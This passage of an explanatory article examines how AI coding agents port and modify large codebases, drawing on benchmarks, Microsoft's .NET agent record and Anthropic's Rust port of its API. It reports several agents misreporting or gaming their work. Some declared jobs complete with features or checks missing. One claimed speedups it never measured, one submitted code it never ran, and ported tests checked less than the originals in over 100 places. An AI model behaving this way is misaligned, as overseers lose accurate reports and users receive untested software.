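There may well be more. The count dates from 8 July, when the Rust version was running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and in preview releases. It didn't become the stable version until 20 August, according to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026). Later bug counts don't show whether the port caused more. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the October release fixed 166 issues, but some of those may be older than the port or belong to features added since.

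The team has also been continuously feeding random input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Random input is good at finding crashes, such as the one caused by an odd number of bytes. It would be much less likely to reveal that a development server had stopped adding a file to a list, because nothing crashes at that point and someone has to know that the file should be there.

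## Parts of a project that must change together

A few lines of code caused each of the four Bun regressions. A port can also fail even when each file is translated faithfully, because files depend on one another and the new versions may not match each other.

### How files depend on one another

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice program is in Java, and one file defines an invoice with a method, `total()`, that thirty other files call. A model translates that file into Kotlin, a newer language that can run in the same program as Java. The model turns the method into a property, `total`, as Kotlin programmers often do, and Java code has to call that property as `getTotal()`. The new file is good Kotlin, but the other thirty still call `total()`, which no longer exists, so the program won't compile.

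Other links are harder to see. Files share types, so they must be consistent about details such as whether an invoice may lack a due date. Build settings list the outside libraries a project uses, and even a correctly translated file fails if it needs a library that isn't listed. Import rules also differ between languages. Files in the same Go package can use each other's private functions, but Rust treats each file as a separate module, so the programmer has to make those functions visible and import them.

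The order in which code runs matters too. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go program that calls a function at start-up to set a global variable, which any function can read. Claude 3 Sonnet copied the line into Rust, but it didn't compile because Rust has to compute the initial values of global variables during compilation. The researchers told the model to use `Lazy`, which runs the function when some code first reads the variable. That compiles, but the function now runs later. If it reads a settings file that changes between start-up and that first read, the two programs will get different values.

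### One wrong type

The same example, a simplified piece of a Go library that checks bank payments, contains a mistake that spreads. One file defines a payment entry with a list of whole numbers. In Go the list can be `nil`, meaning there is no list. The model translated it as a `Vec`, Rust's ordinary list, and the new file compiled even though a `Vec` can be empty but can't be missing.

Another file has a function that checks whether the list exists and then searches it for a special number. The new type gave no way to check whether the list existed, so the model instead checked that none of the numbers in it was zero. If the list is [0, 7] and the special number is 7, the Go function finds the 7 and returns true, but the Rust function sees the zero and returns false without searching.

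The original mistake is in the other file, but anyone debugging this would probably start with the search function, because the wrong answer appears there. Zhang and colleagues found that models often write new code to compile with a faulty piece rather than to match the original program. Each additional file that uses the type then makes the repair larger.

Their remedy is to check each type as soon as the model has translated it. They record the values that pass through the Go program during its tests, convert each one to the new type and back, and check that it is unchanged. A type that didn't allow for a missing list failed this check immediately, and the model's next attempt allowed for one. With these checks, an average of 73 per cent of functions across seven projects of up to 6,600 lines matched the original on every recorded input, compared with 61 per cent without them.

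### An industrial system, file by file

STAR is a company's internal web application for recording working time, with about 400 daily users and 51,000 lines of Java in 1,470 files. In *DepWareTrans*, Chand, Pretschner and colleagues (2026) set out to translate it to Kotlin. They began in the usual way, by giving GPT-5.3 Codex one file, putting the translation into the otherwise unchanged system, rebuilding everything and running the tests.

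The system compiled for 22 per cent of the files and passed its tests for 8.5 per cent. In 13 of STAR's 20 modules, fewer than a quarter of the files compiled. When the model was given the error messages and up to ten attempts per file, the share that compiled rose to 38 per cent, but the share that passed the tests rose only to 9.4 per cent. In the time-recording module, every file eventually compiled but none passed the tests.

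About 97 per cent of the remaining errors were "cannot find symbol", the error a Java compiler reports when code calls a `total()` that no longer exists. One missing name can produce hundreds of these messages, so the figure isn't a share of separate mistakes, but it does show that the system was breaking mostly where code refers to something by name.

Chand and colleagues next gave the model a batch of up to 25 files at a time, with a summary of the outside code that the batch uses. Their tool maps which files use which, then orders the batches so that each comes after the ones it depends on. If several files depend on each other in a circle, none of them can go first, so the tool keeps them together. The table gives the share of files, or of batches, after which the whole system compiled and passed its tests.

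| Project | Single files, with retries | Batches, first attempt | Batches, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons CSV | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| Commons Text | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| STAR | 9% | 8% | 100% |

The clearest case is Commons Text, an open-source library. The model translated every batch correctly on the first attempt, so it had been able to translate the code all along. STAR needed both batching and repeated corrections. The share of its batches translated correctly rose from 8 per cent on the first attempt to 49 per cent after three rounds of corrections and 98 per cent after eight. The comparison with single files isn't perfectly even, because we would expect some advantage from batches having no limit on attempts while files had a limit of ten, but only one batch needed more than ten. In Commons CSV, the method failed on one class of about 3,000 lines that much of the library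 uses.

Working file by file, with retries, succeeded for every file of Commons Codec, a library of 25,000 lines, but failed on most of Commons Text, which has 30,000. How tightly the files depend on each other seems to matter more than the number of lines. Conditions here also favoured batching, since Java and Kotlin can run together and STAR has more test code than program code.

### Broken links, missing features and mixed designs

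*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives agents whole projects to translate. Its 21 open-source programs range from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator. For each one, an agent gets the source code, an empty folder, the build instructions and up to four hours. People use all of these programs through typed commands or web requests, which stay the same whatever language the program is written in, so the benchmark's 11,616 tests can run on both the old and new versions. The agents never see the tests, and the original programs pass them all.

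The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in its maker's agent software and in the open-source OpenCode. Nearly all the translations built successfully. On average, the agents passed 91.3 per cent of the tests on projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9 per cent on those between 10,000 and 50,000, and 15.3 per cent on larger ones.

Size can't be the only cause of the low scores. Some of the large projects are hard for other reasons. The calculator, for example, needs an engine for symbolic mathematics. Two other projects have about 55,000 lines each. Three of the four agents passed between 44 and 52 per cent of the tests on one, a toolkit for WebAssembly, but none passed more than 11 per cent on the other, the task manager taskwarrior.

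A single syntax error can stop a whole translated program from running. OpenCode with Claude translated charcoal-cli, a 16,000-line tool for working with Git, into Python and left a syntax error in one piece of text formatting. Python doesn't detect such an error until it loads the file, so the build succeeded but the program couldn't start, and it passed only one of 195 tests. The translation by OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed all but one. Apart from that error, Claude's version may have been nearly as good, and running it once would have exposed the problem.

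A missing feature is harder to notice, because the rest of the program works. Taskwarrior has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically built 10 to 12 of them. They had plenty of time left, since they averaged between 16 and 39 minutes per project. For Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines, Codex wrote 1,059 lines and stopped. Li and colleagues blame poor planning and suggest that agents can't judge the size of a job before they start. Their logs give some reason to doubt this, since in an earlier trial Codex judged that matching every option of the program jq "seems unrealistic" and went on to consider a shortcut.

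An inconsistent design can pass every test. Go functions usually report an error as an extra result, while Rust programmers have several ways to report one. If two agents choose different ways, their files can both work, but code that uses both has to convert between them, and maintainers have to learn two conventions. Tests that use a program only from outside can't detect this. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a similar benchmark, rates structure and readability separately from test results. That comes closer to measuring inconsistency, but it doesn't count how often a translation mixes conventions.

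### Maps, rulebooks, milestones and inventories

A dependency map, like the one for STAR, mainly prevents broken links. It shows which files the model should change together, but not which choices to make in them.

A shared rulebook settles those choices in advance, as Bun's did. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a planning agent gives every function its new name and lays out the new files before translation starts. Zhang and colleagues paired each of their rules with an automatic check that the model had followed it. When the tool had the rules but not the type checks, 98 per cent of the code compiled. It gave up on all seven projects when it had neither the rules nor the type checks, on average after about a quarter of the work. Rules can also be added during the job. In *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026), which covers part of the chemistry program GAMESS, an agent traced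 a defect that it had introduced and added a rule to the style guide to prevent similar ones.

Neither a map nor a rulebook stops an agent from building 12 commands and declaring the job done. Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMeepo*, address that with milestones and an inventory:

1. One agent studies the old program and lists what it does. Another divides the list into milestones, starting with a version that only has to build and start.
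2. A translating agent completes one milestone at a time. A separate agent then runs the tests for that milestone and all earlier ones, so new work can't quietly break old work.
3. The translating agent gets a report of the failures but not the tests themselves. An ordinary program, following fixed rules, decides when to move on.
4. After the last milestone, an agent that has no tool for editing files compares the old and new programs part by part. Anything missing becomes a new milestone.

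The hardest trial was xcvrd, a 15,554-line program that manages plug-in optical modules in network switches. CodeMeepo moved it from Python to Rust in 13 milestones. The inventory then turned up four missing behaviours that no test covered, including the original's command-line options and a short wait after someone inserts a module. CodeMeepo added all four.

The finished port passed all 105 tests. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, a single agent passed 27 and the researchers' own reconstruction of ReCodeAgent passed 53. CodeMeepo had an advantage because it kept repairing its work against the same tests that later produced its score, with up to six attempts per milestone. The other two could run those tests, but their workflows didn't require them to do so systematically. The trial compares whole workflows, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in test scores came from the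 milestones. The four behaviours were clearly recovered because of the inventory, though an AI model makes that comparison and could miss a fifth behaviour.

*Entropy-based Code Adversarial Translation for Real-world Repository Migration* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also separates writing from checking. Its system moves Android apps of 50,000 to 300,000 lines to Huawei's HarmonyOS. One agent edits the app, another scores the result without access to the first agent's reasoning, and the system keeps an edit only if the score improves. The paper reports 74.7 per cent overall quality, but that figure is partly based on an AI judge's scores, so it isn't comparable with the 15.3 per cent of tests passed on RepoMod-Bench's large projects.

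### The model or the method

Most of the broken links seem to come from translating files one at a time. Chand and colleagues used three models to translate Commons Text into Scala, allowing retries. The models succeeded on only 7 or 8 per cent of files when given one at a time. All three reached 100 per cent when given batches, although GPT-5.4 needed more than five rounds of corrections per batch on average and the others needed less than one.

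Habibi and colleagues found much the same when Claude Sonnet 5 translated the Commons CLI library one module at a time, in separate requests. Of the 271 test failures, 243 came from a single naming mismatch. When the same model translated the whole library in one session, its translation passed 368 of 381 tests. A human programmer who saw only one file couldn't have guessed the names either.

Access to the whole project doesn't solve the whole problem, however. That single agent had a compiler available and still ended its sessions on two small C programs with Rust code that didn't compile. The agents that skipped most of taskwarrior also had all of its source code. In Vals AI's results of 29 October 2026, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8 per cent of the hidden tests. Claude Fable 5 passed every test on 6 of 120 translations of command-line programs, and no other model passed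 every test on any of them. *RepoRescue* (2026), which asks agents to get old projects running again with current software, finds that they differ most on edits that span several interacting files and must preserve an old interface.

Models can keep a large set of files consistent. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built 15 of 17 whole projects from a written specification and an empty folder, though many of these were well known and may have been in its training data. Epoch AI reports that models have rebuilt several entire programs without access to the source code.

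Some of the difference comes from the software around the model. On RepoMod-Bench, GPT-5.2 passed 30.4 per cent of tests in Codex and 43.0 per cent in OpenCode. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude in OpenCode changed the pass rate by only one percentage point.

Models also differ in how carefully they check their work. *XStack* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven agents on moving 20 machine-learning projects from the PyTorch framework to JAX and onto different chips. Every agent had the full source and no time limit as long as it kept working. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 projects, GPT-5.6-sol on nine and the weakest agent on one. Opus ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its work. On one project, GPT-5.6-sol estimated that the full run would take a few hours and submitted the code without running it.

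A workflow can make a model take some of that care when it wouldn't do so unprompted, as CodeMeepo did with Claude Sonnet 5 on xcvrd.

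## Requirements that apply to the whole system

Some requirements don't belong to any one file, so they can fail without an obvious sign. By contrast, a missing name stops a program from compiling, and users discover a missing command when they try to use it.

A cross-cutting requirement is a rule that applies in many parts of a system. In *Aspect-oriented programming*, Kiczales and colleagues (1997) explained why such requirements are hard to handle. Programmers usually give each job its own function or object, but some design decisions don't fit in one place. The code for dealing with failures, for example, ends up scattered through the program and mixed with code for other jobs. They called these design decisions aspects because they cut across a system's basic functions.

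### Forty endpoints and one log

Suppose the wholesaler runs a web service with 40 endpoints, the addresses where other programs can ask it for something. One returns a customer's details, another lists unpaid invoices, and so on. The company has promised its customers a record of everyone who looks at their data, so every read must add a line to a log. In the old program, all 40 endpoints call the same function:

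```
def load_customer(id, user):
    log_read(id, user)
    return database.fetch(id)
```

A model ports the endpoints one at a time. To speed up the one that shows a customer's details, it adds a cache, a store of recent answers in memory:

```
def customer_details(id, user):
    if id not in cache:
        cache[id] = load_customer(id, user)
    return cache[id]
```

The first time somebody opens a customer's details, the program calls `load_customer`, which writes to the log. If a second person opens them a minute later, the program reads them from the cache and doesn't log the access.

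All 40 endpoints still pass their tests, which compare the new answers with the old ones. Even a test that checked the log would probably pass, because tests usually start with an empty cache and read each customer once.

Each function does its own job correctly. `load_customer` logs every read it makes, and the cache returns the right customer. But the requirement covers every route by which customer data can leave the system, including routes added after the tests were written.

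A test of the whole service could catch the gap by sending a long mix of requests and comparing the number of customer records in the answers with the number of lines in the log. The programmer could also prevent it by writing to the log at the point where answers leave the program. Aspect-oriented programming extends this idea by letting the programmer write the logging code once and specify where a tool should insert it. The programmer still has to specify the right places, because logging every call to `load_customer` would again miss cached answers.

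Repeating the log line in every endpoint is riskier, because each copy is another chance to forget it.

### Finding every place

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real task of this kind. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's work. The agent must write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that puts "warning:" before a message and sends it to the program's error output. The instructions require the agent to use this function for every warning in the program.

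Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new `LOG_WARNING()` function and the rest straight to the error output. Users currently see the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output could have found the problem. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the change.

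Microsoft's account of ten months of agent work on .NET, its platform for building and running programs, includes several similar cases. Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote the account, asked GitHub's Copilot agent to remove two obsolete settings from the code. The agent first searched only part of the project and left many occurrences in the tests. It found the rest when Toub told it to search everywhere, and the job eventually changed 112 files.

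In another case, a text-decoding function sometimes reported too little room for the result when there was enough, because it had counted spaces in the input. The agent correctly fixed the case in the bug report, but the colleague who had reported it then found variations of the same bug and had to write a second fix.

Toub also writes that the agent doesn't miss occurrences and gives the five-hundredth the same attention as the first. His own examples show that it does miss some. The claim about equal attention could still be true, since an agent can handle every occurrence it finds equally well and still stop searching too early. Removing old code was nevertheless the agent's most successful kind of work, with maintainers accepting 84.7 per cent of those contributions.

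### Security

The wholesaler's service must also check, at all 40 endpoints, that the person requesting a record is allowed to see it. An ordinary test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's invoice and checks the response, so it passes whether or not the endpoint checks permissions. Security depends on forbidden requests failing, but functional tests mostly show that permitted ones work. A feature can therefore pass all its tests and still show invoices to anyone who requests them.

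To measure how often this happens, researchers have to score the same features separately for function and security. An overall benchmark score doesn't separate the two. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), for example, includes security tasks, but any solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, whether it is insecure or doesn't work.

People miss security flaws too. While checking its tasks, Cognition used an agent that discovered a vulnerability in code from one of the open-source projects, and the company reported it to the maintainers after human review. This is only one case, and the agent was auditing code rather than writing a feature, but it shows that code written by people is not necessarily a secure baseline.

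### Speed and size

A time limit is a cross-cutting requirement because every step uses some of the time. Suppose each line in the wholesaler's log takes 5 milliseconds to write. Nobody will notice the delay when an endpoint shows one customer, but an endpoint that lists 500 customers, and waits for each line before writing the next, takes an extra 2.5 seconds. A test with three customers takes only 15 milliseconds longer. The logging function and the list are both correct, so somebody has to consider them together to see that writing all 500 lines at once would remove most of the delay.

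At Microsoft, performance work had the lowest acceptance rate of any named category, at 54.5 per cent. The agent could write complicated optimisations when Toub told it exactly what to do. It was worse at judging whether a change helped, and would report that code was twice as fast without measuring it. The team requires measurements for every performance change, whoever writes it.

Part of the trouble was that the agent lacked a benchmarking tool, so the team taught it to request benchmarks on dedicated machines and read the results. In one case, measurements on two kinds of processor confirmed that a fix had made text searches faster. In another, the results were disappointing, and the agent found a flaw in its approach and tried a better one, but the team still closed the contribution.

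A change that looks reasonable on its own can also make a program larger. Toub asked the agent to make an internal hashing function use code built into Windows. The agent's first version was a mess of conditions for different platforms, and the agent couldn't test on Windows at the time. After more than 20 rounds of edits, the change also made some compiled programs larger, and the team eventually closed it. Toub's explanation is that the agent struggled to anticipate a design's effects across platforms and build settings.

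### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Other requirements concern how a change fits a project's conventions and design. They matter because people have to maintain the code, even if users never see it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much tests miss here. A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes to a project, and merging it means accepting it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, scored with automated tests. METR, which studies the abilities of AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. They weren't told who or what had written each patch.

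Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with earlier decisions. The researchers therefore also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR uses that figure as its baseline, so if maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, the model gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency.

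Conventions explain only part of the gap. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others for problems such as wordy code or ignoring the project's standards. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality.

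The size of the changes doesn't explain the rejections either. The human patches for these issues changed about 17 lines on average, and even a change that small can be wrong for the rest of the project.

METR acknowledges that the comparison with people is uneven. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise a patch before a project merges it. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and worked without the project's usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. The study found some sign that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading models of each period.

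### Building the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark

FrontierCode turns this kind of review into a repeatable test. Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down their criteria for accepting a solution. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

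Ordinary tests check whether the program works. Other checks limit which files an agent may change and how much it may add. If the agent writes its own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria. To find weaknesses in the grading, each task's author tried to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then submitted a valid solution that differed from the official one. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that a run scores zero if the agent consulted an online source containing the solution.

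Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent could infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same fault, the agent should fix both.

Cognition published scores for eight models when it launched the new version. These are five of them:

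| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The lower scores on version 2.0 don't by themselves show that models are bad at unstated requirements. Cognition reports 43 per cent more blockers, and any extra condition lowers the chance of meeting them all. Suppose a model meets each blocker with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. It will meet all of ten blockers about 60 per cent of the time and all of fourteen about 49 per cent. The two leading models fell by about the same 11 points. The others lost between 19 and 27 points, which is more than this calculation can produce from any starting score. Larger changes or stricter thoroughness requirements may account for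 the rest, but the new version introduced both at once, so the scores can't separate their effects.

Lu and colleagues describe the standards of expert maintainers but don't report how good human programmers would score on the same tasks with the same instructions. There is reason to doubt that they would score close to 100 per cent, because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had already merged. In 80 per cent of the version 2.0 tasks, the official solution also differs from the code that the project originally accepted, often because checking had exposed subtle problems.

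### Ten months of agent contributions to .NET

The .NET record shows what maintainers did with agents' work in a live project. The main repository has about 14 million lines, and mistakes in it can affect millions of developers. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, people with maintainer rights asked the Copilot agent for 878 contributions.

| Who wrote it | Contributions | Accepted, of those decided |
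|---|---|---|
| Copilot agent | 878 | 67.9% |
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 79.7% |

These groups did different work. The staff kept much of the complicated work for themselves and gave the agent smaller, better-defined tasks, which should have raised its acceptance rate. But they also used it for experiments they might never have tried by hand, and the table counts an experiment as a failure if it led to a decision to do nothing. Of the 253 contributions the team closed without merging, 112 were drafts that expired or were abandoned. Claude Opus 4.6, which sorted the closed contributions by reason, attributed only 41 to a wrong approach.

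The accepted work seems to have been sound. The team later reversed 3 of the agent's 535 merged contributions (0.6 per cent), compared with 0.8 per cent of everyone else's. Reversals are too rare for that difference to mean much, and they don't include bugs that somebody fixed without reversing the contribution.

The agent's contributions needed more help from people to reach that standard. People added code to 52.3 per cent of the agent's merged contributions, while someone other than the original author added code to 10.3 per cent of merged human contributions. The median number of comments was 10 for the agent's contributions and 7 for people's. The low reversal rate therefore describes the combined work of the agent and its reviewers, and doesn't show what would have happened if the team had accepted the agent's first attempts.

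Microsoft suggests that old projects are harder because they contain decades of conventions. It contrasts the main repository with a software kit the team started in 2025, where maintainers accepted 77.3 per cent of the agent's work and made about a tenth as many review comments per 100 lines. The kit is far smaller, though, and much of the work on it follows a written specification. Other .NET projects don't fit the pattern, so age alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will do. Maintainers accepted 74.7 per cent of the agent's contributions to Roslyn, which contains Microsoft's decades-old C# and Visual Basic compilers, but only 64.8 per cent of those to Aspire, which began in 2023.

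Outside contributors may be a better comparison than staff for judging the effect of unfamiliar conventions. Like the agent, they had a lower acceptance rate than Microsoft's own engineers, so some of the agent's disadvantage could be what any newcomer faces. Because the tasks differed, it is unclear how much of the disadvantage this explains.

### Does it help to state the requirement?

If a model breaks a rule that nobody gave it, writing the rule down may be enough to fix the problem. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems in its study, and Cognition says models have become very good at following long, careful specifications.

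Changing the agent's setup appears to have made a large difference in .NET. Maintainers accepted 38.1 per cent of the agent's contributions before the team's first change and 69 per cent afterwards. Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model.

The team changed more than the instructions, however. At first, the agent couldn't download the packages it needed to build .NET, so it was submitting code that it had never compiled or tested. The new setup explained how to build the project and gave the agent access to the packages. The first group was small, since the agent made only 24 contributions in all of May, and both the models and the choice of tasks changed over the following months. The team kept adding instructions, but the monthly acceptance rate rose only from 69 per cent in June to 72 per cent the next March, after dipping below 60 per cent in October. This is strong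 evidence that an agent should be able to build and test its work, but much weaker evidence about the value of writing down conventions.

Some of the individual instructions are more informative because they addressed specific mistakes. The agent used to expose private parts of .NET so that its tests could reach them, which makes those parts harder to change later. Toub reports that a note discouraging this reduced it significantly. The team also told the agent not to test for the exact wording of error messages, because the wording changes with the user's language. After this and other advice on testing, reviewers had to delete or rewrite fewer tests. Toub gives no counts for either improvement.

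A stated requirement can still go unmet. Toub asked the agent to get test coverage of a cryptography library as close to 100 per cent as possible, and it reached 71.8 per cent. He asked for more, set a target of 90 per cent, told the agent to continue and finally asked it to concentrate on error handling, but coverage rose only to 75.1 per cent. Some of the remaining code may have been hard to test, but the agent stopped well short of the target without being told to. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, Opus 4.8 was also told to use the function for every warning. It still had to decide whether that meant every line of a warning, and the maintainer disagreed with its decision.

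A request can also contradict a requirement already recorded in the project. One .NET issue was a request for the software to reject certain unusual search patterns. The agent made the change neatly and altered the existing tests to match. When Toub read the altered tests, he realised that the original ones recorded a deliberate decision to allow those patterns, so he closed both the contribution and the issue.

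A controlled experiment would give the same model the same tasks and tools, state the requirement in half of the runs, and count how often the finished system broke it in each half. Only failures in the runs that stated the requirement would suggest that the model has trouble with requirements that apply to the whole system.

People also have to know a rule before they can state it. The .NET team added to the agent's instructions as its mistakes revealed conventions that experienced colleagues had never needed to explain. Until the team writes a convention down, it depends on the few reviewers who know that convention. Two people wrote 36 per cent of the human feedback on the agent's work. One of them, Toub, started nine contributions from his phone during a flight in January 2026. He estimates that they created five to nine hours of reviewing for his colleagues, and three were still open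 a week later.

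## Behaviour that users rely on and no test records

Users can depend on behaviour that nobody on the team thought of as a rule. Suppose the wholesaler's web service returns a list of the warehouses that stock a given cable. The documentation doesn't specify a sequence, but Leeds has always come first, so one customer's program always buys from the first warehouse listed. A port returns the same warehouses in a different sequence, with Aberdeen first. The port passes its tests and matches the documentation, but the customer's cable now comes from Aberdeen instead of Leeds.

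### Hyrum's law

During a couple of years spent moving low-level infrastructure, Google engineer Hyrum Wright noticed that once an API has enough users, it doesn't matter what its contract promises, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody" (Nordic APIs, *What Does Hyrum’s Law Mean for API Design?*). Programmers call this Hyrum's law.

The more users a program has, the more likely it is that at least one of them relies on a given quirk. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of relying on it, independently of the others. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent. With a million users, it is 99.995 per cent. The law can't be literally true of every detail, and it doesn't predict how much harm a change would do. But a team with a million users would be unwise to assume that any given quirk is safe to change.

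Users may rely on behaviour that nobody chose. tom1299 (2022), in *Hyrum's Law*, points out that a system inherits some of its behaviour from its programming language and libraries, and that its developers may not know about it. In an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*, an API always happens to return the items of a collection in the same order, though no order is guaranteed, and users may assume that the order means something. Porting a system to a new language is unusually risky because it replaces much of this inherited behaviour at once.

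The old program is a fuller record of what users need than its tests are, because it produces an answer for any input, including those that no test covers. A team can check the new version against the old one by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results, which programmers call differential testing.

The old program's answers don't show which of its behaviours people rely on, or which answers are wrong. Live traffic shows which requests people send, but not what their programs do with the replies.

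### Anthropic's tests and its traffic

The Messages API was harder to check than to write, partly because, as Anthropic notes, it is difficult to define "correct" in a way that covers everything. When Anthropic built the service in 2023, it just passed requests to the model and returned the replies. Anthropic wrote it in Python because its research code already used that language. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026), a Japanese report on the API's move to Rust, says that by late 2025 the service checked each request, converted it into the form that the model reads, split it into tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and ran safety classifiers on it. It also sorted each reply into text, reasoning and requests to use tools.

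Anthropic first rewrote only a slow part of the program, moving the code that interprets the model's output into Rust and leaving the rest in Python. That cut the API's processor use by 8 to 10 per cent, but the program now crossed between the two languages three times for every token. The company decided that the saving didn't justify the extra complexity, and later had Claude port the whole program.

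About 700 integration tests, which check several parts working together, were supposed to show whether the port was right. They were tied to the Python code, however, so they had to change along with it. When Anthropic inspected the ported tests, it found more than 100 places where the new version checked less than the old one had. An invented example shows how this can happen:

```
assert vat == 4.25    # original test
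assert vat > 0        # weakened test
```

The weakened test accepts £4.25, £4.24 and £400. It still passes, so a team that looks only at the pass rate has no reason to suspect it. Bun avoided this risk because its tests could run unchanged against both versions.

Even the original tests could cover only a small part of what customers might send. A service with 20 features that can each be on or off has 2²⁰ combinations, or a little over a million. Testing them all at one second each would take 12 days for a single model.

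By April 2026 the Rust version was passing about 98 per cent of the 700 tests and failing roughly 14. Anthropic then compared the text that each version prepared for the model from real customers' requests. The two texts were identical for only about a quarter of the requests. One fault in something that most requests use can spoil most of the matches, so this result doesn't mean that three-quarters of the code was wrong. But a customer would have had much more reason to care about the share of matching requests than about the test pass rate.

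One difference involved emoji. Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that allows two ways of writing a character such as 🙂. Python's standard JSON library replaces it by default with the code `\ud83d\ude42`, which takes 12 bytes. Rust's usual library writes the character itself, which takes 4. A program that decodes the JSON gets the same emoji either way, so the difference is harmless for most services. But a language model reads the JSON without decoding it, so the two versions were giving Claude different text.

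Claude accepts almost any text, so a few changed bytes in its input can change the reply without causing the visible error that an ordinary program would often give. A customer who gets a slightly worse answer has no way of tracing it to the JSON library that changed the bytes.

Taken alone, this is a local mistake, like Bun's crash on files with an odd number of bytes. A programmer who knew both libraries could have predicted it. To see that the difference matters here, the programmer would also need to know what reads the text.

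### Comparing both versions on live requests

Anthropic addressed this by running the two versions side by side on real traffic, which engineers call shadowing. The technique is older than coding agents. Anthropic's post links to GitHub's 2016 description of Scientist, a tool for doing it.

Shadowing a language model has two complications. Claude can answer the same request differently each time, so two separate runs would disagree even if the code around them were perfect. A second run could also count twice towards the customer's bill and usage limits. Anthropic's procedure avoided both:

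1. Both versions receive a copy of the customer's request and turn it into text for the model. A program compares the two texts.
2. The model runs once. Both versions then process that single output, and the program compares the results.
3. If anything differs, the program records the stage at which it happened, the position in the text and the size of the difference. It doesn't record the text. Anthropic says it didn't read customers' requests or Claude's replies.
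4. Every 10 to 30 minutes, another program sorts these records into kinds. It alerts a coordinating copy of Claude only when it finds a new kind.
5. The coordinator assigns each new kind to another copy of Claude and opens a thread in Slack, the company's chat system, where engineers can follow the work.
6. The assigned agent guesses the cause and writes a request of its own that produces the same difference. It then changes the Rust code until the two versions agree. For the text going into the model, each comparison takes less than a second because the model doesn't have to run.
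7. An engineer reviews the fix. If it passes, it joins the live comparison, which shows whether that kind of difference has stopped appearing.

The third step works because a given fault tends to leave the same trace. With the sizes above, for example, each 🙂 would make the Rust text 8 bytes shorter than the Python text. If two unrelated faults left similar traces, an agent might fix one and miss the other. The trace would then keep appearing in the live comparison, and somebody would have to look again.

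The procedure also covers only the requests that customers send while it is running, and no amount of sorting changes that. It may miss a job that a customer runs once a year. This gap is still much smaller than the one left by 700 tests, since any request that customers send often will appear many times.

An experiment at the software company Rank One Labs suggests that agents are unreliable at finding what a rewrite has left out, even when they can read both versions. *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes how researchers gave agents finished changes with one behavioural check removed. The agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the change had only moved code to new files, but in just 8 of 74 where it was a full rewrite of 2,782 lines. They often declared the work complete with the check still missing. The rewrites differed from the moves in several ways, so the cause isn't certain,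 but most ports are more like the rewrites.

### A fix that matched and still failed review

By the middle of May, one of the largest remaining differences came from the web search tool. When a customer lets Claude search the web, the service adds a description of the tool to the model's instructions. The Rust version left out this description. Claude proposed copying it into a file and having the Rust code read it from there. With that change, the two versions matched.

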